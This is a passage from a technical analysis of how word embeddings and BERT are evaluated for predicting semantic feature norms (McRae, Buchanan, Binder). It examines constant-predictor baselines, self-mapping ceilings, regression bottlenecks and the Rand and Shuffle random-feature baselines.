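Another reason is probably that the regression is trained on one task and scored on another. Most training values for a McRae feature are zeros that stand for missing labels, so the regression learns mainly whether people listed the feature for a concept. Scoring leaves out the unlisted features, so the score depends only on predicting which listed features hold for all members of the category and which hold for only some.

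Suppose that 3 of 400 training concepts have one feature, always labeled "all" (1), and 40 have another, always labeled "some" (0.35). Over all 400 concepts, the rare feature averages 3/400 = 0.0075 and the common one averages 40 × 0.35/400 = 0.035. The regression's default therefore ranks the common feature higher, although "some" is a lower value than "all". The most-common-value predictor skips missing labels, so it predicts 1 for the rare feature and 0.35 for the common one, which is the correct order.

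Which quantifier fits also depends heavily on the feature. In Dernoncourt's example of *yam*, all the annotators chose "all" for "a vegetable", but for "is orange" one chose "some" and two chose "most". Category features will usually get "all" whatever the concept, while colours often won't. Much of what an embedding might contribute, such as the fact that yams are vegetables and don't have wings, doesn't affect the score.

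The McRae result shows that the score of 0.346 was poor evidence for the intended mapping, but the word vectors may still contain information about the concepts. The runs with random vectors test this more directly because they change only the input. Replacing random vectors with word vectors raised the regression's ρ from 0.087 to 0.332 on McRae and from 0.419 to 0.572 on the animals. Nearest neighbour also improved on the animals, from 0.400 to 0.524, so animals with similar vectors agree on more features than randomly chosen ones do.

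Random vectors score 0.419 on the animals even though they contain no information about the test animals. The regression still learns the average of each feature, which is a sensible prediction when the data is fully labelled, and the random inputs only add noise to it. Random vectors score poorly on McRae because missing labels distort these averages.

A nearest neighbour chosen by random vectors is a random other animal, so 0.400 is an estimate of r, the typical correlation between two animals. By the √r formula, a constant predictor that uses feature averages could reach about 0.63. That figure is only approximate for labels this coarse, but it is higher than the 0.554 from predicting each feature's most common value. Averages can score higher because they distinguish a feature that no animal has from one that a third of them have, while the most common value is "no" for both. If the estimate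 is right, a good constant predictor would also have matched Herbelot and Vecchi's result on the animals.

### Choosing the constant to suit the measure

Even when each feature is scored separately, a predictor that gives every concept the same value can score well if the measure, like accuracy, does not depend on differences between concepts. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from their word vectors, using a separate logistic regression for each attribute. Their baseline predicts the majority answer for yes-or-no attributes, such as World Bank membership, and the training mean for numerical ones, such as population.

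On the yes-or-no attributes of cities, the baseline was right 97% of the time and the word vectors 99%. Many of these attributes, such as the one for each US county, apply to very few cities, so the baseline answers "no" to everything. Gupta and colleagues call its predictions useless despite the 97%. For countries, the accuracies were 86% and 90%, but the F-scores, which depend on finding the positive cases, were much further apart, at 0.13 for the baseline and 0.51 for the word vectors.

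The baseline also changes how groups of attributes compare. The regression was 96% accurate on the group about casualties, where the baseline scored 97%, and 95% accurate on memberships of organisations, where the baseline scored 86%. Of these two groups, the word vectors helped only with the memberships.

For numerical attributes, Gupta and colleagues insert the predicted value into the ordered list of all countries' real values and count how many places it is from the correct position. They take the median over the test countries and divide by the length of the list, so 0 is best. For countries, the baseline scored 0.35 and the word vectors scored 0.22. For cities, the baseline scored 0.35 and the word vectors scored 0.25.

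The mean is a poor constant for this measure, however. A few very large countries pull the mean population far above that of a typical country, which puts the prediction near one end of the list. A prediction at the median would be in the middle, so the correct positions would be between zero and half a list away, and the typical distance would be about a quarter of the list, or 0.25. The word vectors' averages of 0.22 and 0.25 are little or no better than that. For population, the word vectors scored 0.25 against the mean's 0.42, but guessing the median could match their score.

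Other attributes pass this stricter test easily. Latitude and longitude scored 0.07, and fertility rate and carbon emissions per head scored 0.12. As a check, the numerical codes that the ISO standard assigns to countries scored 0.26, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.23. These codes follow roughly alphabetical order, so ordinary text about a country gives little clue to its code. The vectors seem to help only for attributes that text would be expected to describe.

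### Classifiers that learned which words are categories

Constant answers can also go unnoticed in a model that receives both words of a pair. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) studied classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as *cat* implies *animal*. The classifiers receive the vectors of both words, either joined end to end or subtracted, and learn from labelled pairs.

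Levy and colleagues first found that many classifiers were memorising words. On BLESS, one of their five datasets, a classifier given only the second word of each pair reached an F1 of 0.96, and adding word vectors did not improve the score. If *animal* appears in many correct training pairs, answering "yes" whenever it appears again works well. They therefore split the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and testing. Property inference has no equivalent safeguard. Cross-validation holds out concepts but keeps the same features, so the regression can always learn how common each feature is.

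Even with the vocabulary split, classifiers that saw only the second word scored within five points of the best full classifier on four of the five datasets. On the fifth the gap was 11 points, so the first word helped there. Levy and colleagues recombined the words of the correct test pairs into mismatches such as *banana* and *animal*. Classifiers accepted these mismatches at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted correct pairs, so one that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would accept about 75% of the mismatches. They concluded that the classifiers had learned which words are typical category names, not whether a particular word belongs to a category.

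A linear classifier that takes the vectors of a word and a candidate category as input ranks the categories in the same order for every word, as a constant predictor does. Its score has the form a·x + b·y + c, where x is the word's vector, y is the category's vector, a and b are learned weights, and c is a constant. The difference between the scores of two categories y₁ and y₂ is b·(y₁ − y₂), which doesn't depend on x. A classifier that prefers *animal* to *tool* for *cat* must therefore prefer *animal* to *tool* for *hammer*.

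Partial least squares can rank the features differently for each word, because each feature has its own column of weights in M. The ranking stays constant only when the embedding has little effect on the predictions.

Levy and colleagues tried to fix their classifiers by adding a term for the similarity between the two words. The classifiers had accepted mismatched pairs 0.935 times as often as correct pairs, and the new term lowered this ratio to 0.618. But compared with the better of the two linear classifiers, F1 rose on three of the five datasets and fell on the other two.

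## What the method scores when it is given the answers

A constant predictor shows how well the method can score with no information about the word. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured the opposite extreme, in which the regression receives the answers as its input. To get this self-mapping score, they replace the BERT embeddings with the feature matrix itself:

Upper(Y) = PLSR(Y, Y),

where PLSR(X, Y) is the score of partial least squares when it predicts Y from X. If *raven* is the held-out concept, the regression receives raven's own features and tries to return them. They call the result an upper bound, since no input could share more information with the norms than the norms themselves.

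| Norms | BERT | Self-mapping | BERT as a share of self-mapping | Rand, from BERT | Rand, self-mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1@10) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1@10) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Binder (ρ) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.27 corresponds to 3.2 correct features in the top ten for a McRae concept with an average number of features, compared with 2.9 for BERT. So the regression misses most of a concept's features even when its input contains all of them.

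### Two readings of a small gap

Herasimchyk and colleagues take the small gap as evidence against property inference. If the method can hardly predict the norms from the norms themselves, a score may depend more on the method's limits than on the information the embeddings and norms share. Comparing scores on two datasets would then not show which one an embedding captures better. They conclude that the upper bound largely determines the results.

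The same numbers also support the opposite reading. BERT was trained on text, not on the norms, yet on McRae its vectors score 93% as high as the answers themselves. The ceiling can't explain why BERT gets so close to it, since always predicting the ten most common McRae features would probably score about 0.085 under the same ceiling.

A low ceiling makes comparisons difficult. If 0.27 is the maximum on McRae, an embedding with far more information than BERT's could score only 0.02 higher. But whether 0.27 is the maximum depends on why the self-mapping score is so low.

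### Why the regression can't copy its input

The regression would copy a list of features exactly if M were the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the identity matrix for 2,526 features has rank 2,526, and the regression for McRae is limited to rank 25.

The steps of partial least squares show what it does instead. When X = Y, the directions u and v that maximise Cov(Yu, Yv) are the same, namely the direction along which the concepts' feature vectors vary most. The vectors p and q then also equal u. After k rounds, the formula for M reduces to

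M = UUᵀ, so ŷ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)UUᵀ,

where y is the concept's true feature vector and the columns of U are the k directions of greatest variation. This is principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data. Reduced-rank regression gives the same answer: setting X = Y in the solutions of Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven leaves only the k largest components of Y. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) describes this case as encoding a message into fewer numbers and then decoding it.

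The self-mapping score measures how much of a feature list remains after compression to k numbers. If the norms cover only animals and vehicles and k = 1, the single dimension will roughly separate the two groups. Given the full entry for *duck*, the regression then returns the features of a typical animal, and "waddles" gets a low value even though it was in the input. With 25 dimensions, the regression can distinguish narrower groups, such as birds or musical instruments, but it still loses most of what is specific to one concept.

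The software's default scaling, which gives every feature the same variance, may make this worse. If one training concept has eight features that no other concept has, those eight columns become identical after scaling. Together they form a direction with eight times the variance of a single feature. Some of the 25 dimensions may therefore describe single training concepts, which doesn't help predict a held-out concept.

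### Unlearnable features and the narrow bottleneck

The regression cannot predict a feature that occurs with just one concept, whatever the value of k. Holding out that concept leaves only zeros in the feature's column, so the regression predicts zero. This applies to 67% of McRae's features.

Herasimchyk and colleagues treat this as a main reason for the poor results on sparse norms, but going by their own counts, it seems to explain only a small part of them. These features fill 23% of the non-empty cells, so the average concept has about 3.1 unlearnable features and 10.3 learnable ones. The learnable ones are enough to fill the top ten, so the maximum score for an average concept is still about 0.85. Some concepts have fewer than ten learnable features, which would lower the average maximum, perhaps to around 0.75, still far above the self-mapping score of 0.27.

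Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the small k. With BERT as input, F1 on the training concepts rises from 0.33 to 0.79 when k goes from 25 to 300. Both regressions were trained on these concepts' features, including the unique ones, but the one with k = 25 can't reproduce them.

McRae also has few concepts, and even an unrestricted regression can't learn to copy 2,526 features from 487 training examples. It can only reproduce the part of a held-out concept's feature vector that it can build from the training concepts' vectors.

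Buchanan helps to separate these causes because it has nearly 4,000 training concepts and about as many features. Only 37% of its features occur with a single concept, and they account for about 2% of the concept–feature pairs. A perfect top ten would score about 0.78 for a concept with an average number of features, but the self-mapping score is only 0.22, or fewer than three correct features out of ten. Compressing thousands of features into 80 dimensions can explain that gap, while unlearnable features and a shortage of concepts can't explain much of it.

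Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the low ceilings to sparsity, which does contribute. Features that few concepts share don't vary together, so a few dimensions can't summarise them. But a larger k would preserve more of them. The simplest test would be to repeat the self-mapping for McRae and Buchanan at several values of k and see how quickly the score rises.

### Random numbers that predict themselves

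On Binder, the self-mapping score is 0.52 even when random numbers replace the ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that random numbers contain some learnable structure when the dataset is small. The bottleneck is a simpler explanation that doesn't require the random numbers to have any structure.

Binder has 62 features, and k is 20. If the 62 columns are independent noise, no direction matters more than another, so any 20 directions keep about 20/62, or 32%, of a new word's variance. The correlation between the full vector and the part that survives is the square root of this share:

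√(k/m) = √(20/62) ≈ 0.57,

where m is the number of features. Spearman's ρ is usually slightly lower than this ordinary correlation, at about 0.55 here. The measured score is 0.52. The regression has learned nothing about the noise and is just passing on a third of the numbers it received. When the input is BERT, which contains none of those numbers, the score falls to 0.01.

If k were 62, the regression would learn the identity matrix and score 1.0 on held-out words for both the real ratings and the random numbers. The Binder ceiling therefore depends on k and on how strongly the features correlate with each other.

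In the real ratings, the features are strongly correlated. In *Toward a brain based componential semantic representation*, Binder and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, on the ratings of 496 nouns and verbs, and found that 16 factors account for 81% of the variance. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, the same as the self-mapping score. The exact match is partly luck, since the regression uses 20 dimensions and the average ratings also raise the per-concept ρ. Still, compression alone can account for a score of about 0.90.

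The 0.01 for random numbers on McRae probably has a different cause. If Rand's numbers are positive and F1@10 counts every cell above zero as a listed feature, all ten features in any top ten are correct. Precision is then 1, but recall is only 10/2,526, so F1@10 is 20/2,536, or 0.008, whatever the regression predicts. Herasimchyk and colleagues say, correctly when BERT is the input, that the random matrix can't be predicted because it has no regularities. But under this scoring rule, even a perfect copy of the matrix would get 0.01.

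### Whether the score is an upper bound

Increasing k eventually worsens predictions for new words in ordinary property inference, but not in self-mapping. Each additional direction adds more of the input to the prediction, so the squared error on the scaled features can only fall or stay the same, even for held-out concepts. The k that minimises BERT's error is therefore not the best k for self-mapping.

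Herasimchyk and colleagues report only the k they chose for BERT on each dataset. They appear to have used it for self-mapping too, since the score of 0.52 for noise on Binder is close to the score expected with k = 20. If so, 0.27 and 0.22 are limits only for the chosen values of k, and a larger k would probably raise them.

The other results come very close to these limits. On Buchanan, BERT scores 0.21 at k = 300, which is 0.01 below the self-mapping score. On McRae, a neural network with 300 hidden units scores 0.26, also 0.01 below. The self-mapping score at k = 300 could be much higher, so we can't conclude that BERT has captured 95% of the available information in either case.

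For a fixed k, principal component analysis gives the lowest squared error of any rank-k prediction, but only on the training concepts and in the units that the software uses. It does not guarantee the highest F1@10 on held-out concepts. An embedding could therefore outscore the norms themselves if it led the regression to choose directions that generalise better, for example because fewer of them describe only one training concept.

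At k = 25, BERT and the norms both have to predict features through 25 dimensions. BERT does nearly as well as the norms, so its vectors seem to contain most of the broad distinctions that 25 dimensions can carry. The comparison can't show whether they also contain finer details, such as the fact that ducks waddle, because the method would discard those details either way.

Under this narrow reading, we also can't compare datasets by dividing each score by its ceiling. BERT reaches 93% of the self-mapping score on McRae and 82% on Buchanan, but the two regressions use 25 and 80 dimensions. With 80 dimensions, the input has to supply finer distinctions to score as well as the norms do. The lower percentage on Buchanan could therefore mean that the test is harder, not that BERT encodes Buchanan's features less well.

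### Agreement between people as a ceiling

Disagreement between raters also limits the score, whatever the value of k. If raters disagree about how strongly *dog* relates to a feature, their average rating includes chance variation that no embedding could predict.

Binder and colleagues measured this in a way similar to the per-concept score. For each word, they correlated one person's 65 ratings with the group's average ratings. They dropped about 7% of the rating sessions because this correlation was below 0.5, usually a sign of careless answers. The correlation averaged 0.785 across the remaining sessions, with about 29 raters per word. BERT's 0.74 is therefore close to the typical correlation between one person's ratings and the group's.

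A model can predict the average of 29 people's answers better than most individuals do, because the average is much more stable than one person's answers. A single person's correlation with the group, 0.785, is therefore not a ceiling, and Chersoni and colleagues already exceeded it with BERT, at 0.82. The real limit depends on how reliable the average is. A correlation of 0.785 with the group implies that two individual raters correlate at about 0.60. With 29 such raters, a model that predicted people's shared judgement perfectly would correlate with the measured average at about 0.99.

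Other ratings of this kind are similarly stable. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* covers six dimensions, including vision, emotion and time, with 30 raters per word. Intraclass correlations, which measure how consistent the ratings are, exceed 0.9 for all six.

BERT's 0.74 on Binder is 94% of a single person's agreement with the group, 82% of the self-mapping score and about 75% of the maximum that the noise in the ratings allows. Only the noise limit applies to every method, and it leaves plenty of room for improvement. All three percentages include credit for matching the average ratings, which a constant predictor would also get right.

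Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, adjusted their scores for human agreement directly. Their method doesn't train a regression. To estimate the size of animals, they drew a line in embedding space from words such as "small" and "tiny" to words such as "big" and "huge", and measured where each animal fell along it. They tested 52 pairs of a category and a feature, including animals by size and cities by cost, and collected ratings from 25 people for each.

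The median correlation between the positions and the average ratings was 0.47. The median correlation between one rater and the average of the others was 0.76. Grand and colleagues treated this agreement between raters as an upper bound and divided each correlation by it, which raised the median to 0.61. They capped the adjusted values at 1 because a prediction can agree with the average better than one rater does.

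This adjustment is too generous for the same reason as before. When 25 raters agree this well, a perfect predictor could correlate with their average at nearly 0.99, and dividing by that would raise 0.47 only to about 0.48. Human agreement is also a poor guide to which features the method predicts well, since it correlated with the method's success at only 0.22 across the 52 combinations. The method's results ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities, and most of this variation must have causes other than human agreement.

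Noise matters more for some sets of words. In the 31 combinations with significant results, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement between raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66. People agree less about the size of moderately large animals than about the size of whales and mice, which may explain part of the drop in the method's score.

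### True features that nobody listed

For listed features, omissions are probably a bigger problem than disagreement. On McRae, an average of about seven of BERT's top ten features for a concept aren't on that concept's list. If three of those seven are true anyway, as "has teeth" is for *cat*, BERT's real precision is 0.6 rather than 0.3.

Omissions affect self-mapping too. Given the entry for *cat*, the regression may predict teeth because similar animals have them. To get a perfect score, it would have to reproduce the gaps in the list as well as the features. The ceiling may therefore be low partly because the scoring counts some correct predictions as wrong.

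Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, used the language model GPT-4o to fill in the missing features. They dropped McRae features with fewer than five concepts and merged near-duplicates, such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", leaving 278 features. They then asked the model whether each feature is a common trait of each of 1,854 concepts. The number of concepts with "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335, with "lays eggs" from 39 to 83, and with "is dangerous" from 121 to 299.

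Part of this increase comes from the larger set of concepts, since the original norms had only 541. The share of concepts that taste good rises from 5% to 18%, which suggests many omissions from the original lists, although the new set may also contain more food. But the share that lay eggs falls from 7% to 4%, and the share that are dangerous from 22% to 16%, so the counts alone don't show that the original lists were incomplete for these two features.

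*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it keeps the concepts and features the same. People listed features for the 786 concepts, and the researchers selected about 8,200 of those features. An open language model, Flan-T5 XXL, then judged every concept-feature pair that people hadn't listed, more than 6.4 million of them. It answered "true" for 534,010, and GPT-4o checked those answers.

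| | Features as people listed them | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Average features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

People list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans, but when asked, most agree that it also applies to a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. Most features listed for only one concept therefore seem to result from how people make lists. Features that apply to many concepts can distinguish them in combination, as Binder's 62 ratings do. This weakens Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument that such norms are almost inevitably sparse because features have to be sparse to distinguish concepts.

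The completed norms may contain many false entries. Suresh and colleagues tested the models on pairs that people had judged unanimously, and the models separated true from false well. But people disagreed on about 40% of the 10,545 pairs they checked, so there was no clear standard for testing the models on those. The second check, by GPT-4o, also seems to have removed very little, because the average of 700 features per concept is roughly what the 534,010 answers and the original lists would give together with hardly any rejections.

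Their second study suggests that the added features are still useful. They chose 1,424 sets of three concepts, each with a target and two options, where the original and completed norms disagreed about which option was more similar to the target. People's majority choice matched the completed norms 86% of the time. In one set, the completed norms place *accordion* closer to *flute* than to *geyser*, while the original norms do the reverse.

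Completed norms would also need a different measure. If a concept has 700 true features, a perfect top ten gets an F1@10 of only 20/710, or 0.03, because ten predictions can include only ten of the 700. Oneata and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate classifier for each feature and scoring it across concepts. That also removes the bottleneck, since thousands of features no longer have to share 25 dimensions.

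## What happened when the features were random or shuffled

Self-mapping shows how well the regression can do when its input contains the answers. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested how well it does when there is nothing to discover, by keeping BERT's embeddings as the input and replacing the real features with random ones. Their two ways of doing this, Rand and Shuffle, gave very different scores.

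### How the two baselines work

Rosenfeld and Erk reproduce six features from the McRae entry for *knife*: "a utensil" (19 people), "found in kitchens" (18), "used with forks" (16), "a cutlery" (15), "is dangerous" (14) and "a weapon" (11). If these were its only features, the other 2,520 cells in its row would be zero.

Rand replaces all 2,526 cells, including the zeros, with random numbers. Every feature then applies to *knife* to some degree, and the McRae table goes from 0.5% full to completely full.

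Shuffle keeps the table sparse. It assigns *knife* six random features, perhaps including "has feathers" and "grows in gardens", by setting those features to 1 and all others to 0. The table therefore no longer records how many people listed each feature. Herasimchyk and colleagues first used values other than 1 and report that the choice of value makes no significant difference on the sparse norms.

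They then fit and test the regression as before. A correct prediction for *knife* is now one of the random features it received, not one of its real ones. These are the results for partial least squares, with the self-mapping score for each version of the features:

| Norms | Real features | Real, self-mapping | Shuffle | Shuffle, self-mapping | Rand | Rand, self-mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
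| McRae (F1@10) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1@10) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Binder (ρ) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The neural network gave almost the same results. With BERT as input, it scored 0.11, 0.06 and 0.33 on Shuffle, and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00 on Rand.

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that even random features are somewhat predictable if the table is sparse enough. They also point out that anyone reading the scores in the usual way would think BERT encodes Shuffle's features better than Rand's, although it encodes neither.

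### What chance alone would give

An F1@10 of 0.10 on McRae means about 1.2 correct features in the top ten. This is surprising because the random assignment is unrelated to BERT.

Suppose that Shuffle draws a concept's L features uniformly from all m features in the dataset. The regression's top ten for a held-out concept depends only on that concept's embedding and on the training data, and the draw is independent of both. Each of the ten predictions is therefore correct with probability L/m, however good the regression is. The expected score is

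F1@10 = 2 × (10L/m) / (10 + L) = 20L / (m(10 + L)).

For an average McRae concept, with L = 13.4 and m = 2,526, this is 0.0045, which corresponds to one correct feature for every 19 concepts. For Buchanan, with L = 15.6 and m = 3,981, it is 0.003. Longer lists raise this value only slightly, since the formula never exceeds 20/m, which is 0.008 for McRae.

The reported scores are about 20 times the level expected by chance, too large a difference to be luck. Over all 541 McRae concepts, uniform draws would produce about 29 hits, while a score of 0.10 requires more than 600. So either Shuffle didn't draw uniformly from the full list of features, or some other part of the procedure differs from the description.

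### Common features that stayed common

The most likely explanation is that features common in the norms were also common after shuffling. Suppose that 100 of the 541 concepts have the feature "made of metal". A shuffle that preserves frequencies gives this feature to about 100 random concepts, so a model that predicts it for every held-out concept is right about 18% of the time. A uniform shuffle gives each feature to about three concepts, so the same predictions are right about 0.5% of the time.

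A shuffle could easily preserve feature frequencies by accident. The McRae norms contain 7,259 concept–feature pairs, and "made of metal" would appear in 100 of them. Drawing features from random pairs therefore favours common features, unlike drawing from the list of 2,526 distinct features.

Other researchers preserve frequencies on purpose. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses three shuffled versions of the labels for each task. All three keep the distribution of labels and remove only their connection to the text. *Where meaning lives* shuffles each feature's values across words, which leaves the feature's average unchanged.

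If Shuffle preserves frequencies, the embedding contains no information about which concept received which feature, so on average no predictor can beat the constant predictor that always names the ten most common features. As with the real norms, that predictor's score on McRae is about f/633, where f is the mean number of concepts that have each of those ten features. A score of 0.10 requires f to be about 63, or 12% of the concepts. On Buchanan the score is about f/5,678, so a score of 0.06 requires f to be about 340, or 8% of the concepts.

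These frequencies seem plausible. On McRae, Shuffle's 0.10 is also close to 0.085, the rough estimate for the constant predictor based on Rosenfeld and Erk's frequency baseline.

The neural network's results also fit this explanation. The network does slightly worse than partial least squares on the real features of all three datasets, but slightly better on shuffled McRae and Binder. A method that makes smaller adjustments away from the average should score better on shuffled features, where every adjustment is noise, and worse on real features, where the adjustments are useful. The differences are only 0.01 to 0.03, however, so this is weak evidence.

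Uniform draws could also produce these scores if the pool contained only about 115 features for McRae and 200 for Buchanan, but Herasimchyk and colleagues describe drawing from all possible features in each dataset.

The paper doesn't specify the probabilities with which Shuffle picks features, so it is unclear whether Shuffle draws them uniformly or preserves their frequencies. The shuffled matrix would provide a simple test. Hardly any McRae feature should occur with more than ten concepts if the draws were uniform, whereas the most common features should occur with dozens if Shuffle preserved frequencies.

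What Shuffle is a baseline for depends on whether it preserves feature frequencies. A uniform shuffle removes both the frequencies and the link between embeddings and features, so the drop from 0.25 would combine two effects. A frequency-preserving shuffle keeps the frequencies but removes that link and the tendency of features to occur together. Its score then estimates how much of the regression's score comes from common features, and the remaining 0.15 on McRae must depend on the embeddings.

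### The ceiling falls too

Sparsity alone doesn't determine the ceiling. Shuffle leaves each concept with the same number of features, so the table is as sparse as the original. But the self-mapping score falls by about half, from 0.27 to 0.13 on McRae and from 0.22 to 0.11 on Buchanan.

The likely reason is that real features occur in groups. Things with feathers usually have beaks and wings, so one intermediate dimension can help predict all three. Shuffling breaks up these groups, so knowing that a concept has one feature gives no information about the others, and 25 dimensions can carry very little of what distinguishes one concept from another.

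This also explains why BERT's score on shuffled McRae (0.10) is so close to the self-mapping score (0.13). Even with the target features as input, the regression can reproduce few of them and mostly predicts common features. On Buchanan, the regression has 80 dimensions and can reproduce more of its input, and the gap is wider (0.06 against 0.11).

Herasimchyk and colleagues rightly take the small gap on shuffled features as further evidence that a score near the ceiling doesn't demonstrate shared information. BERT shares no information with the shuffled McRae features, yet it reaches 77% of the self-mapping score on them, so the 93% it reaches on the real ones is less impressive than it looks.

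However, BERT scores 0.25 on the real McRae features, nearly twice the ceiling of 0.13 that the method reaches on shuffled features when given the answers as input. BERT's scores on the real features are also above the shuffled-feature ceilings for Buchanan (0.18 against 0.11) and Binder (0.74 against 0.59). BERT's embeddings must therefore be related to how real features are distributed over concepts, although this doesn't show that they encode each feature separately.

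### Shuffled ratings on Binder

The description of Shuffle doesn't work for Binder. Every word in Binder has a rating on all 62 features, so choosing 62 random features and setting them to 1 would produce a row of ones for every word. The features in such a row can't be ranked, so ρ would be undefined. Herasimchyk and colleagues must have done something else to get 0.30, but they don't describe it.

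One possibility is that each word's ratings were shuffled among its features. *Dog* would keep its 62 ratings, but its 5.35 for vision might move to pain. All features would then have nearly the same average, so BERT would have no common ranking to learn and should score about 0, as it does on Rand.

Another possibility is that they shuffled each feature's ratings among the words, so that *dog* might receive the vision rating of *love*. Features with high ratings would still have high averages, so a regression could get a positive score by predicting those averages. The 0.30 fits this possibility much better.

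*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper, describes the shuffled matrices as preserving only sparsity and value ranges. Three of the follow-up's four authors also co-wrote the earlier paper. If "value ranges" means the range of each feature, preserving them could also leave some features with higher averages than others. If it means the overall range from 0 to 6, preserving that range couldn't explain a score of 0.30.

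The self-mapping score provides another check. Suppose that the feature averages alone give a per-concept correlation of 0.30, and that the rest of each rating is noise. The averages then account for a share r = 0.09 of the variation within a word's ratings. Self-mapping reproduces this share in full and keeps about k/m of the noise, so its correlation should be

√(r + (1 − r)k/m) = √(0.09 + 0.91 × 20/62) ≈ 0.62.

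Spearman's ρ is usually slightly lower, and the measured score is 0.59. Both Binder results for Shuffle are therefore about what one would expect if the features had somewhat different averages but were otherwise random.

Chersoni and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the real Binder ratings but replacing each word's embedding with a random 300-dimensional vector. They then fitted partial least squares as usual. The predictions had an average ρ of 0.20 per word but −0.01 per feature, compared with 0.82 and 0.77 for BERT. Since random vectors contain no information about the words, the 0.20 must come from the feature averages. These averages don't affect the per-feature score, which was near zero, as it should be for random vectors.

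Their result also gives a rough estimate for the constant predictor on Binder, which neither paper reports. Fitting random vectors adds noise to the predictions, so simply predicting the averages would score higher than 0.20. In their preliminary test, the explained variance for random vectors was −0.73, which means that the noise added 73% to the squared error of predicting the averages. Let a be the variance of the feature averages divided by the typical variance of one feature across words. If the noise is independent of the ratings, then

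0.20 = a / √((a + 1)(a + 0.73)),

which gives a ≈ 0.21. Without the noise, the correlation would be √(a/(a + 1)), or about 0.42.

This estimate treats ρ as an ordinary correlation and combines results from two different splits of the data. Still, it suggests that a constant predictor would score well below the 0.74 that Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained with BERT. It also makes Shuffle's 0.30 unsurprising, since a regression on shuffled ratings would predict the same averages with some added noise. A per-feature score for Shuffle would test this explanation, and should be close to zero if the explanation is right.

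### Why Rand can't score above 0.01 on the sparse norms

BERT's score of 0.25 on McRae is far above the 0.01 for Rand, the standard baseline in this comparison. But Rand's low score may come from the scoring rule rather than from the random numbers being unpredictable.

If all the random numbers are positive and count as listed features, every predictor scores 0.008 on McRae, as with Rand's self-mapping score. Under the same assumption, every predictor scores 20/3,991, or 0.005, on Buchanan. Both figures round to the reported 0.01.

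Herasimchyk and colleagues don't state the range of the random numbers or how they scored them, so this is an inference. They describe the baseline as an attempt to predict "the correct features" from the random numbers, which might mean that they scored the predictions against the real norms. But a random top ten would then score about 0.0045 on McRae and 0.003 on Buchanan. The Buchanan figure in particular is too low to round to 0.01, and with over 4,000 concepts, chance could hardly raise it enough.

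In the same paper, they say that F1 does not apply to norms such as Binder's because every feature has a positive value. Rand turns McRae and Buchanan into tables of this kind. Chronis and colleagues scored McRae and Buchanan by average precision over the top k predictions, where k is the number of features a concept has. On Binder, this measure is always 1 because all features count as correct, so they used squared error instead. On a Rand matrix of positive numbers, average precision would also be 1, whatever the regression predicted.

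Comparing Rand with Shuffle on the sparse norms is therefore misleading. On McRae, Rand can't score above 0.008, while a perfect prediction of the shuffled features would score about 0.85. The rise from 0.01 to 0.10 isn't evidence that random features become easier to learn when the table is sparse, because the measure couldn't have detected any learning on Rand.

The comparison on Binder is sound because ρ works for dense tables and both baselines use it. The shuffled ratings scored 0.30 and the random numbers 0.01, which suggests that the shuffled ratings contain a common ranking that the random numbers lack.

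### Where the real scores lie

Shuffle is a much more demanding baseline than Rand. BERT's score on the real McRae features is 25 times its score on Rand but only 2.5 times its score on Shuffle. Using Shuffle as the floor and self-mapping as the ceiling, the position of the real score is

(real − Shuffle) / (self-mapping − Shuffle).

Herasimchyk and colleagues don't calculate this ratio. The figures below come from their published scores, and the ranges show how much rounding to two decimals could change the result.

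| Norms | Real minus Shuffle | Self-mapping minus Shuffle | Position of the real score | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.15 | 0.17 | 88% | 82–94% |
| Buchanan | 0.12 | 0.16 | 75% | 69–81% |
| Binder | 0.44 | 0.60 | 73% | 72–75% |

On all three datasets, BERT scores closer to self-mapping than to shuffled features. Its top ten contains on average about 1.8 more correct features per concept than the top ten from shuffled features on McRae, and about 1.5 more on Buchanan.

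These percentages don't measure how much of the norms' information BERT contains. A larger k would probably raise the ceiling and lower all three percentages. The floor is also uncertain because it is unclear how Shuffle was constructed. If Shuffle even partly flattened the feature frequencies, a constant predictor would score higher on the real norms than on the shuffled ones, and some of the gain would come from common features rather than the embeddings.

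These results also don't show that BERT captures McRae's features better than Buchanan's, because which set ranks higher depends on how one calculates the gain. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* divides the difference between the real and shuffled scores by the shuffled score. On this measure, Buchanan scores higher, with 2.0 against McRae's 1.5, although McRae has the larger difference between real and shuffled scores.

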